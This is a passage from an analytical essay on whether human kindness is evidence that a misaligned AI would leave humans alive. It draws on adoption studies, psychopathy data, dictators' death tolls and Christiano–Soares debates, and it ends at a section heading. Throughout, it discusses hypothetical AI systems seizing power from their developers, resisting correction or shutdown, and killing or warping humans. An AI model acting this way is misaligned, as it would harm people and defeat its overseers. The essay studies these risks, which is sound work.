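The English and Romanian Adoptees study looked at children whose early lives were far outside the normal range. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, young children in Romanian institutions had too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any personal care. In the early 1990s, British families adopted some of these children, most of them into comfortable and stable homes. The researchers compared 165 Romanian adoptees, who had spent up to 43 months in institutions, with 52 adoptees from within Britain who had not suffered such deprivation.

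In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (2017), Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues followed Romanian and British adoptees to the ages of 22 to 25. The 67 Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who came straight from their families, did about as well as the British adoptees. The 98 who had spent more than six months did much worse. They had higher rates of autism symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and a condition called disinhibited social engagement into adulthood. Many had an IQ below 80 as children but caught up by their twenties, while emotional problems became much more common over the same period. Fifteen of them, about a fifth, had no problems at any assessment.

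These measures reflect social ability more than goals. Disinhibited social engagement means being too friendly with strangers, intruding on them, and not noticing social boundaries. A child who climbs into a stranger's lap has missed something about how people behave, but she isn't indifferent to people. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* classes 26 Romanian adoptees as having had marked autistic features in childhood, but difficulty in reading other people is also different from not caring what happens to them.

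The researchers also asked about dishonesty, fighting and defiance. These conduct problems are the study's closest measure of willingness to harm others, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues do not list them among the lasting effects of deprivation. This is some evidence that severe early deprivation doesn't usually make people malicious. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured what the adoptees would give up for other people, and if more had stayed in the study, since only 72 of the 98 most deprived took part as young adults. The deprivation also ended early, and all these children then spent many years with families who looked after them, so we can't infer from them what a whole childhood without care would do.

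Later help may have made some difference. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that Romanian adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by the age of 11 improved more afterwards in their autism symptoms, attention, social disinhibition and IQ. Bullying, stressful events and the adoptive mother's distress did not predict these changes once the analysis adjusted for other factors. The study was observational, and children with the worst symptoms got more help and had more room to improve, so the help may explain only part of the improvement. Most of the adoptive families also functioned well, so it is hard to tell how much a bad one would have mattered.

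### How often concern for others fails to develop

Psychopathy is the most obvious case in which an ordinary childhood does not produce an adult who cares about others. The psychiatric description goes back to the 1940s, when Hervey Cleckley defined psychopathy by traits such as lack of remorse and an inability to love, rather than by crime. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The estimate was only 1.2% in studies that used the leading clinical checklist, the PCL-R, or one of its versions.

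Both numbers are uncertain. Individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, and the uncertainty around the 1.2% runs from 0% to 3.7%. Seven of the 16 samples were of university students, who scored higher than people from the wider community, where the estimate was 1.9%. Much of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the number of psychopaths depends on the cutoff researchers choose, which is usually 30 points out of 40 on the PCL-R.

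Robert Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and some of its points are for conduct, including juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record, so a cold but law-abiding person can score lower than an equally cold thief. A high score is therefore not a direct measure of lethal indifference. A psychopath may be fond of a few people or enjoy having an audience, and most would lose a great deal if everyone else died.

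Counting psychopaths also misses most killers. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 27.8% of homicide offenders reached the PCL-R's threshold. Many of the rest presumably cared about somebody and killed anyway, out of anger or for money. We therefore can't infer from the prevalence of psychopathy how many people would kill for a sufficiently large reward. It supports the more limited claim that people who seem to lack remorse and affection altogether are a small minority, despite the enormous variety of human upbringings.

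### Whether upbringing needs a brain with social drives

Byrnes accepts that human childhoods often produce compassion but denies that learning among other agents is enough to explain it. In his view, an agent cares about others for their own sake only if something in its reward system supports that concern. Otherwise, it will learn to predict and use them as it would anything else. People who grow up around pocket calculators, for example, become skilled at using them and replace their batteries, but don't become deeply attached to them.

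Byrnes uses a brewer and his yeast as an example of two parties who benefit from each other. The brewer keeps the yeast warm and fed because he wants beer, and he need not care about it beyond that. Byrnes thinks indifference is the normal case for a learning algorithm and needs no explanation, just as people don't have to explain why they don't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. He considers compassion the surprising result, and looks for its source in the social drives that human babies already have.

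One critic replied that Byrnes was drawing too much from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so kindness could never benefit a player. The critic argued that if the two sides had partly compatible aims, a program would learn to achieve its own in a way that let the other side achieve theirs. Byrnes answered that anticipating another player's moves is not the same as accommodating their preferences, unless the other player can take revenge. He is right about the distinction, since an agent that cooperates only because it benefits has no kindness in Christiano's sense.

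The evidence from twins fits Byrnes's view reasonably well. If callousness depends more on genes than on which home a child grows up in, innate differences in the brain are a natural explanation. He guesses, with low confidence, that typical psychopaths are under-aroused, so events that would alarm or distress most people barely affect them. He points to reports that a low resting heart rate helps predict which young people will become violent criminals, and that stimulants improved the behaviour of some severely callous children. Neither finding proves that a missing social drive is responsible. Heritability doesn't prove this either, since genes may also affect a child's goals by changing how other people treat them.

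If Byrnes is right, the billions of human childhoods are far less independent than they look, because almost every child starts with roughly the same social drives. They are good evidence that these drives lead to concern for others under very different kinds of upbringing, but much poorer evidence about how an agent with different drives, or none, would turn out.

Turner and Pope could accept nearly all of this. They never claimed that every learning system would become kind, and the social drives may be simple enough for engineers to copy once identified. But the human case would then be useful mainly to developers who set out to copy those drives. It would give little reassurance about a system whose developers chose its rewards for other purposes, unless the system picked up human concerns another way, such as from human writing.

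### Selecting the kindest person

Pope also argued in the comments that the differences between people are a reason for optimism. Critics often point out that many people are not kind enough to be trusted with great power over others. Pope asked how much selection it would take to find someone who was. Each yes-or-no choice that halves a group provides one bit of selection, so choosing one person from a group of *n* takes log₂(*n*) bits. Finding the kindest person in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and finding the kindest in a billion takes about 30.

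A pessimist in a related discussion thought that perhaps only one person in a billion could be relied on never to abuse weaker beings such as animals. Selecting that person from the public would take only about 30 bits of information, less than is normally used to store four letters of text. Picking the best of a random group is also a very inefficient way to improve anything. Pope reasoned that if such a weak method makes a large difference to kindness, then whatever produces human kindness probably has room for improvement.

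The example shows that a person can be unusually kind without having an unusual brain. The drives and experiences that produce an average person can, in a favourable combination, produce a much kinder one. That counts against the idea that ordinary human kindness is close to the limit of what such a process can produce.

But bits measure how selective the process is, not how much kindness it produces. If kindness followed a bell curve, the kindest person in a thousand would be about three standard deviations above average and the kindest in a billion about six, so tripling the bits would only about double the gain. If nobody in the group had any kindness, selecting among them wouldn't produce any.

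The calculation also assumes that someone can recognize the kindest person. A selector has to judge by what people say and do, so the person chosen from a billion candidates may be the one best at seeming kind. Pope acknowledged that it is not always easy to select for kindness itself rather than a more accessible sign of it. The problem gets worse with more candidates, because they are more likely to include someone exceptionally good at faking kindness.

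The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard it would be to build a kind machine, as Pope's own comparison with flight shows. No bird can lift a ton, not even the strongest in a billion, but engineers who understood wings eventually built cargo planes that can. Kind machines might likewise become easy to build once someone understands how human kindness develops. Without that understanding, the 30 bits apply only to choosing among people, who already have drives that an AI system may lack.

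## Whether human restraint would survive greater power

Very few people want everyone dead. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes those who try to end humanity or civilization as a small and distinct subset of terrorists, and even the well-known examples often aren't strictly omnicidal. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed thirteen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to exterminate the rest, but a handful is consistent with the second premise.

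The premise also covers lethal indifference, where the usual evidence is much weaker. People rarely kill on a vast scale, but hardly anyone has ever had the power to do so.

### Means and motive

Émile Torres (2016) asked who would destroy the world if the means were available. Humanity's survival so far does little to answer this. Suppose *m* people have at some time been able to kill everyone and get away with it, and each would have done so with probability *p*. If their choices are independent, the chance that humanity survives them all is

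(1 − *p*)^*m*

If *m* is zero, this equals 1 whatever *p* is, so humanity's survival is no evidence about *p*. If *m* were 20 and *p* were 5%, humanity would still have a 36% chance of surviving. The real *m* is probably zero. Leaders of nuclear states come closest to counting, but even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a leader who started one could expect to die in it.

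Kallenborn and Ackerman find that people who wanted to destroy humanity have always been far from able to do it. They add that an attempt would currently be much easier for a group than for one person, and that most of the group would have to share the motive. Few ideologies can persuade several competent people to help end the world. A technology that let one person do it alone would remove the safeguard of having to recruit others, even if no one's goals changed.

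Counting the people who say they want humanity dead doesn't solve the problem either. Simon Knutsson objected to one such list because it seemed to leave out people who keep quiet, as well as those whose moral views imply that killing everyone would be right. Such a list may also include people who would never act on what they said. Above all, it misses people who have no wish to kill everyone, and so nothing to announce, but who would accept human extinction in exchange for something they wanted, such as a private galaxy.

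*Who shapes global risk* rules out most conventional terrorists as would-be destroyers of the world, since rebels fighting to free their country have no reason to kill the people they want to free. This is a good reason to think the rebels aren't omnicidal, but it isn't evidence of how they would treat foreigners who were in their way.

### Inability, fear and caring

People may refrain from killing because they lack the means, because they fear retaliation, because they need the potential victims, or because they care about them. These reasons look alike in ordinary life, but greater power should affect them differently. A person who gains the means to kill is no longer restrained by inability, and fear and dependence fade as other people become less able to retaliate and less useful. Only caring would protect people from someone who had nothing to fear from them and nothing to gain by keeping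 them alive.

The best evidence would come from people who could do harm, would not be caught, and needed nothing from the victim. Minor cases are common. People leave money to strangers in their wills, although no one can repay or punish them once they are dead, and some people give anonymously. Fear does not easily explain all of this.

Restraint in small cases is poor evidence about what people would do with much more to gain. Someone who returns a lost wallet gives up only a few hundred dollars, and laboratory games in which one player can safely take another's money have similarly small stakes. People's treatment of animals, which can't retaliate either, is less encouraging.

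From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the American stockpile was small at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. Caring may have contributed, but the other two kinds of restraint were enough to explain the outcome.

### Rulers with great power

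Dictators are a closer test because they have removed many of the people who could punish them. The death tolls below are rounded from commonly cited historical estimates, which vary widely. The populations are also approximate, especially for Hitler, whose territory changed throughout the war.

| Ruler | Deaths | People under his control | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol Pot, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million | 8 million | 19–25% |
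| Stalin, 1928–53 | 6–20 million | 170 million | 4–12% |
| Hitler, excluding combat deaths | 11–17 million | 250 million | 4–7% |
| Mao, famine of 1959–61 only | 15–45 million | 650 million | 2–7% |

None of these men was trying to kill everyone. Pol Pot wanted a self-sufficient farming society without money, cities or class enemies. Stalin wanted to industrialize a peasant country quickly and to eliminate anyone who might threaten his rule. Mao wanted to overtake the industrial powers through collective farms and backyard steel furnaces. Hitler wanted a racial empire in which Germans would settle the east.

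The averages don't show what happened to particular groups. Hitler's regime murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, using trains and guards to do so even while it was losing a war. His kindness towards Jews, *k* in the earlier notation, was therefore negative. Mao's famine looks more like indifference. His government kept exporting grain while peasants starved, and many of them would have lived if he had been willing to miss some targets and accept some embarrassment.

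The Khmer Rouge came closest to stating lethal indifference as a policy. Survivors recall officials telling people deported from the cities that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss, which describes a *k* of zero almost exactly. The officials had been fairly ordinary people before the revolution, and many were very young.

At least three-quarters of the population survived under each of these rulers, which is strong evidence that even terrible rulers are not omnicidal. But this doesn't show much about whether humans are safe with absolute power, because a ruler needs farmers to feed him and soldiers to guard him, so he would have had to spare most people even if he cared about nobody.

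To separate dependence from caring, one might look at people who were of no use to the ruler. From 1939, Hitler's regime killed disabled patients in its own institutions, about 70,000 of them in gas chambers by August 1941. Hitler halted the gassings after relatives and clergy protested, but staff continued to kill patients less openly by starvation and injections. He seems to have ordered the halt because he feared public opinion, which mattered to him even at the height of his power. The protests are better evidence of caring, because the protesters took a considerable risk for people who could do nothing for them, although many were defending their own relatives.

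A defender of the second premise could reply that dictators are a biased sample, because people who rise to the top of a violent movement are probably more ruthless than most. Among people who might gain great power, David Althaus worries especially about those with malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and those with fanatical ideologies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Stalin, Mao and Hitler.

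If that diagnosis is right, an average person given absolute power might do much better than Stalin. In the discussion around the essay, one co-author argues that the values of whoever holds power matter more than the imbalance of power. His example is the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had an enormous advantage over its rivals and wars between states were unusually rare. But American presidents also faced elections, courts and Russian nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace was due to their values.

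The four rulers are a biased sample of humans because people who gain great power have usually sought it, but the same selection may apply to AI systems. A system that had to seize power from its developers would not be a random draw from all the systems that training produces. The rulers also needed many thousands of helpers. Some were fanatics, but others wanted a promotion or feared for their families, and their restraint gave way under pressures much weaker than the offer of a galaxy.

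### Whether kindness would survive reflection

A person who kept caring about others after suddenly gaining power might still reason themselves out of caring. A very capable agent could examine and revise its goals far more thoroughly than any person has, so its kindness would have to survive that revision too.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares argues that human restraint probably wouldn't survive greater power. He imagines an AI system that is kind to smiling humans in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. When the system notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone or just as easily drop it. Or it might be kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might then decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose. Soares admits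 that the details of each example are implausible. His general point is that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can greatly change how it behaves.

People have the first inconsistency too. Most would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but do much less for a dying child abroad. Of those who notice this, some give more to charity and many do nothing, but hardly anyone concludes that they should let the nearby child drown. That is evidence that human kindness tends to survive this particular conflict, but only mild evidence, because people reflect among friends who would be horrified if they decided to let the child drown, and an agent with no equals would not have that check.

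Soares also gives the example of someone who enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and who stops after reflection even though the pleasure was the stronger motive. The example shows that a motive's strength is a poor guide to whether it will survive reflection. That undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism, because if a slight doubt can override a strong pleasure, a slight kindness might override a strong desire for more galaxies.

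Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a related argument in an exchange with Paul Christiano. He thought it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he would not favor beings alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead and seemed more worth caring about. An AI system might similarly direct its kindness towards an idealized human and regard actual humans as poor examples.

Christiano took this to be a kind of impartial optimization that would spare nothing for those who already exist, but Habryka said he meant something more general. He compared it to a pre-modern person finding it strange that future people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people stopped believing that "gods" was a useful concept, rather than sacrificing the gods to some other goal. Habryka expects that a powerful mind examining concepts such as "existing",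 "weak" and "preferences" would likewise stop finding them useful.

The comparison with people who stopped serving the gods is weaker than it looks, because they stopped mainly after concluding that the gods didn't exist, and no amount of reflection will show that people don't exist. Reflection might show that "preference" is vaguer than we thought, but a doctor who can't tell exactly what a delirious patient wants can still be confident that the patient doesn't want to be killed.

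Christiano replied that Habryka's claim was a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for a long time. He did not believe that they would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing agents. Another participant said that he might let surplus copies of himself be switched off to free resources, because he would agree to it, but would probably keep alive anyone who objected. Habryka's forecast about himself may be correct, but he is unusual, and nobody has reflected for long enough to test it.

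In a neighbouring exchange, Soares suspected that most human concern for weaker creatures includes an urge to improve them, and that an AI system with different tastes might "help" people in ways they would find as bad as death. He said he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that also taught the fish the meaning of friendship.

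Christiano replied that ordinary people consult those they are trying to help, and that most would try something else if the creatures hated the proposed help. They would certainly notice that the creatures did not want to be murdered, and so would not murder them. He granted that some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, at least without further reflection, but thought this was peculiar to utilitarians.

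The habit of consulting people matters because compassion is not enough to keep them alive unless it includes some respect for their wishes. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss the "benevolent world-exploder", a figure R. N. Smart described in 1958, who ends all human life to end suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this platform. Like the cultist who hopes to deliver souls to paradise, the world-exploder is not strictly omnicidal, and he cares about suffering. But he gives no weight to what his victims want, so he has no kindness in Christiano's sense.

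Soares answered that weak creatures may have inconsistent preferences. They might agree to each step of a plan and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the outset, like a teenager with the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. Another participant suggested that anyone worried about this could leave the creatures alone. Soares's worry is reasonable, but it concerns people's quality of life more than their survival. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep humans alive but warp them.

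### Carlsmith's test for humans

The doubts about reflection are part of a broader idea called value fragility, which is that if a powerful agent optimized the future very hard for slightly wrong values, the result would be nearly worthless by the right ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example is an agent that has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and so repeats one excellent experience forever.

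The usual argument for value fragility is that two standards can rank ordinary options similarly and extreme ones very differently. Someone who chooses between two flats by floor area will often pick the one they would have liked better. If they search the whole world for the largest floor area, they will choose a building like an aircraft factory, which would be a bad home. An agent with enough power to rearrange galaxies has far more extreme options, and the one that scores highest on a slightly wrong standard may be no better than a random one by the right standard.

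In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't limited to machines, because people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of an optimal experience, or with a life of bliss inside a simulation. Yudkowsky counts both as ways to lose nearly everything of value, so if they still held these views after reflection, they would be about as bad as a paperclip-maximizer by Yudkowsky's standard. Classical and negative utilitarians agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly what the best pleasure is, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste.

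Selfishness makes the problem worse. If Bob mainly wants good things for himself and Sally mainly wants good things for herself, they can be badly misaligned with each other even without any subtle philosophical disagreement.

The reply that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough is, according to Carlsmith, a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that Soares describes AI minds as a mess of conflicting parts whose final goals depend on how they sort themselves out, a description that fits human minds too. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can't trust even yourself after reading a book or falling in love, since your values may have shifted slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but he thinks the assumptions behind the standard case for AI catastrophe point toward it.

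An optimist can take the result as a sign that the test is too strict. If nearly every human fails it, including people who would obviously never hurt anyone, then it doesn't distinguish safe agents from dangerous ones, and an AI system's failure is weak evidence that it would kill us. A commenter under the essay makes a similar point about population growth. Every birth adds someone whose values differ from yours and reduces your share of the world's power, but few people think ordinary population growth is a disaster for them.

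A pessimist can accept the test and conclude that humans offer no reassurance. We have never found out what our neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators, and Carlsmith observes that we deliberately prevent such situations through checks and balances and many other constraints. On this reading, people live together safely largely because no one is powerful enough to do without the others. An AI system with human-like values but no such limits could still cause a catastrophe.

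The optimist has the better case on extinction, and the pessimist has the better case on power. Value fragility is about how good the future would be by someone else's standard, whereas the argument from the human case is about whether people would be alive in it. A dictator could fill distant galaxies with a kind of pleasure you consider worthless and still leave the Earth alone, provided *k* was slightly greater than *c*. Carlsmith later made the related point that adding a little concern for what other agents value can be enough to make value fragility false. In the 2024 essay he says that many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live.

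But he offers this as a judgement, without evidence from anyone who has held such power, and the rulers in the table are a reason to doubt how widely it applies. He also does not think that spreading power among many agents would be enough. If all of them were indifferent to human welfare, people would probably fare badly however well the agents got along.

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith observed that humans lack a quality many researchers want in AI systems, a willingness to accept correction. They generally won't let anyone shut them down, and they don't like being brainwashed. Yet they are not omnicidal, though he qualified this with "yet", since no human has become dictator of the universe. He suggested that an agent might be safe without total obedience or perfect values, for example by being law-abiding, cooperative and nice. People manage this fairly well, but they do it among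 others of roughly equal strength. Being law-abiding and cooperative is much easier when others can enforce the law or refuse to cooperate in return.

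## How much a single example can show

The third premise is that humans are evidence about what other imperfect optimization processes produce. Even if few people are omnicidal or lethally indifferent, a sceptic can object that humans are a single example, and an optimist can answer that there are eight billion of them. The right count depends on which process one wants to learn about.

### Eight billion people and one species

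Each childhood is a separate trial of upbringing, but the same evolutionary history shaped every child's brain. Observing billions of people can therefore teach us a lot about how humans turn out, but very little about the agents that other optimization processes would produce.

Statisticians have the same problem when they survey several people from one household, whose answers tend to resemble each other. Let *ρ* be the share of all variation in kindness that lies between intelligent species rather than within them. For estimating how kind such species usually are, *n* members of one species are worth

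*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent draws. If half the variation lies between species, eight billion people are worth two draws. If a tenth does, they are worth ten. Nobody can measure *ρ*, because that would take at least two highly intelligent species. Byrnes's view implies that it is large, since he thinks a learner without social drives would normally be indifferent to others.

The ideal experiment would be to run evolution again. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a second run of primate evolution would reliably produce kindness and true friendship. Nobody can do this experiment, so both their view and the opposite one are guesses.

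Human cultures may add fewer extra examples than one would think. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all are equal in his eyes, played a large part in ending most slavery. They add that many early societies were not very universalist. If concern for strangers spread from a few sources, the modern societies that have it are not independent examples.

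However, the argument from the human case requires much less than universalism. A Roman who kept slaves might still have given up a billionth of his fortune to save the lives of all foreigners. But keeping his slaves alive was not evidence that he would, since he needed them.

### Updating on one success

Let *q* be the chance that an imperfect goal-shaping process yields mostly non-omnicidal agents. Before looking at humans, a person might spread their belief over the possible values of *q* in many ways. One convenient family of spreads, the beta distributions, has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like counts of successes and failures already seen. The average value of *q* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and one new success raises it to

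(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)

If every value of *q* seems equally likely, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the human case raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. If someone starts with an estimate of 1%, the result depends almost entirely on *a* + *b*, which measures how firmly they hold that estimate.

| Starting estimate | *a* | *b* | Estimate after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 1%, held loosely | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50% |
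| 1%, held less loosely | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 1%, held firmly | 1 | 99 | 2% |

Someone who holds the 1% loosely thinks *q* is probably much lower than that. The loose spread gives a 93% chance that *q* is below one in a thousand, and a little under a 1% chance that it is above one half. The human case changes this spread so much because a success is far more likely if *q* is large than if it is tiny. The firm spread gives only about one chance in 34,000 that *q* is above even 10%, so a single success hardly changes it.

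Two people can therefore agree on 1% before considering the human example and disagree widely afterwards, because they leave different amounts of room for the possibility that non-omnicidal agents are common. A firm 1% estimate, which one example would barely change, is hard to justify from experience. It resembles having watched a hundred such processes and seen one succeed, but people have observed only one. Its justification would have to come from theory, and the argument from possible goals doesn't establish which goals evolution or training tends to produce.

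The last column of the table is about another process of the same kind, and AI training may not be one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI training shares humanity's *q* and an 80% chance that the human case is irrelevant to it. Someone who held the 1% loosely should then give an AI system a chance of

(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 1%) ≈ 11%

That is still eleven times the original estimate. Someone who started at 50% would move only to 53%, so the human case matters most to people who were pessimistic but unsure.

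The table also assumes that humans are a success. That assumption is fair for omnicidal agents in the strict sense, but the same calculation is needed for lethal indifference, where the success is much less certain. If one is only 60% sure that people are not lethally indifferent, the loose 1% rises to about 30% instead of 50%.

### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023, in the comments under a post in which Soares claimed that cosmopolitan values don't come free. Soares meant that an AI system won't come to care about a broad range of other beings merely by becoming intelligent. Christiano disputed only the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He still gave AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions.

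Christiano's evidence was the single example of humans. He thought it safe to say that people collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker agents want. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. A millionth is then $100 million, and a single large animal charity can spend more than that. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to weaker agents. He found it striking that anyone could be so confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

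Soares also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because he suspected that people want to improve the creatures they help. Another commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens, and concluded that humans, Christiano's one known example, were less benevolent than Christiano thought. This is a reasonable doubt about whether humans count as a success, although someone can be content for chickens to die out and still refuse to kill living ones for a trivial gain.

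Christiano also had an argument that didn't depend on humans. If an agent's preferences are a mess of many separate parts, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. Suppose there are *N* independent parts, each with a chance *p* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a million parts and a *p* of one in a million, this comes to 63%. If that one part controlled a millionth of the agent's resources, it could easily keep humans alive, going by the estimates of *c* in the first section.

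Someone asked why such an AI wouldn't also have tiny cruel preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies. Christiano answered that he was only disputing the claim that it would be indifferent, which concedes that the argument supports unpleasant kinds of concern as well. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a different answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, arguing that preferences are not independent. People who want to preserve nature may also want to edit out the parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. A million weak preferences don't help much if one strong preference can override or redirect them all.

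Soares then tried to summarize Christiano's case in numbers, which readers sometimes attribute to Christiano himself. In this summary, having seen kindness arise once, we might start with about a 50% chance that it will happen again. Arguments about the peculiarities of human development might reduce that to 10%, but they shouldn't reduce it to 0.1%, especially for very weak preferences. But Christiano had said under the earlier post that he could see getting down to 50% but not to 10%. In this exchange, he accepted 50% "or even somewhat lower" and called a figure near zero a joke.

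Soares conceded part of the point. He said that haphazard drives might commonly lead to caring about existing agents, and that this plausibly supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a random misaligned AI would keep humans around and warp them, though he was unsure what he would finally conclude. That chance is small, but he had begun by doubting that even humans care about existing agents.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that Christiano was right about 0.1%. Someone with a loose starting estimate, however low, has to move to about 50% for processes like the one that shaped humans. To end at 0.1% for AI systems, they would have to be about 99.8% sure that the human case is irrelevant to AI training. Ending at 10% is much easier, because it requires being only about 80% sure. A firm starting estimate could justify 0.1% more directly, but the firmness would also need to be justified.

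Christiano found one argument for a lower figure compelling. Most human evolution happened before humans were very intelligent, whereas engineers keep training an AI system as it becomes smarter. He agreed that if kindness were a serious handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it, but he doubted that the handicap would be serious.

### Whether people drew the target around themselves

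People may expect other minds to be kind only because humans happen to be kind, which makes kindness seem like a natural property for a mind to have. They may be making the same mistake as someone who sees a bullet hole in the center of a target and credits the shooter with good aim, when the shooter fired at the side of a barn and painted the target afterward. Creatures with some other quirk might be just as impressed by that quirk and just as wrong to expect it in other minds.

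The objection works well against many human traits. Nobody should give a 50% chance to aliens liking ice cream, since the question only arises because humans like it. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, even if its own members are unkind.

The reply is convincing for survival. A species that resembled ants might not care what happened to individual workers, but it would still want to know whether its colonies would last. The more detailed the question becomes, the more it reflects specifically human concerns. Soares could accept that granting creatures' wishes within some budget is fairly natural for a mind. He was much more sceptical that a mind would do right by them in a way humans would find reasonable, because that standard may depend on a long list of human tastes. If Anyone Builds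 It describes an AI that counts all life forms almost equally as people and therefore builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Whether slight, odd concern would help its recipients is a separate problem, but the human case is clearly better evidence for survival than for good treatment.

Even for survival, the reply doesn't justify a starting estimate of 50%. One participant in the thread suggested that figure because "will it be kind?" is a yes-or-no question about which we know nothing. But one could just as well divide minds into kind, indifferent and hostile ones, which would make the estimate a third, or divide the indifferent ones further and get a lower figure. Showing that nobody rigged the question removes a reason to ignore the human case, but it doesn't establish what we should believe before looking at that case.

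### Whether many accidents make kindness rare

Pessimists can also discount the human case because human kindness seems to depend on a long series of accidents. Christiano counted about ten in Yudkowsky's account. In this account, early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. They tended to live near their allies, and they understood other people by using their own minds as a model. Later they acquired religions and came to believe in objective moral truths. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think that aliens might have about a 5% chance of following a similar path, and AI systems almost none.

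Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten different things each made humans somewhat kinder, other species would probably have some of them, or similar ones. Nothing guaranteed that humans would get unusually many. Someone listing the causes of human kindness will also leave out the ones that humans happened to lack.

The disagreement depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 50% chance of being present in an intelligent species. Only one species in 1,024 will be kind if kindness requires all ten causes, while all but one in 1,024 will be kind if any one cause is enough. If each cause adds an equal amount of kindness, the average species will have five causes, and about 95% will have at least three. In that case, a species with no kindness is less likely than it would be if there were only one cause.

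*Niceness is unnatural* gives some reasons to think the causes behave more like requirements. Soares points out that a mind which adopts some of its partners' goals still has to settle how much of them to adopt, how long to be patient, which kinds of cheating to notice, and how to guard against being exploited. A very different mind might settle each of these differently and end up with something humans would not recognize as niceness. His list is more persuasive about friendship than about survival, because an agent could be impatient, easily offended and a bad friend, and still not think it worth killing everyone for a billionth of its resources.

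Christiano's argument is weaker where it relies on the ten causes being independent. Several of them arise from living in small groups of similar creatures, so a mind that never lived that way might lack most of them. *Human Values Are Contingent* describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Evolution might have given them precise instincts about who shared 50% of their ancestry and who shared 12.5%, and they might never have developed a general warmth that could extend to strangers. If a single difference can remove five causes, ten causes offer much less protection than they seem to.

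Yudkowsky and Soares write on the same page that they would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. The 1% is an illustration rather than an estimate of *q*, since someone who wouldn't be shocked by 1% might not be shocked by 20% either. They add that they would put a much higher probability on finding such concern in an alien society than in an AI that grew out of solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

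One commenter who replied to Christiano took a similar position. Christiano had persuaded them that the chance of evolved aliens being kind was somewhat higher than 5%, but they still thought AI systems were unlikely to be kind. Pessimists who reject the fourth premise can therefore concede much of the third without becoming much more hopeful about AI.

### Whether only a harmless species could ask

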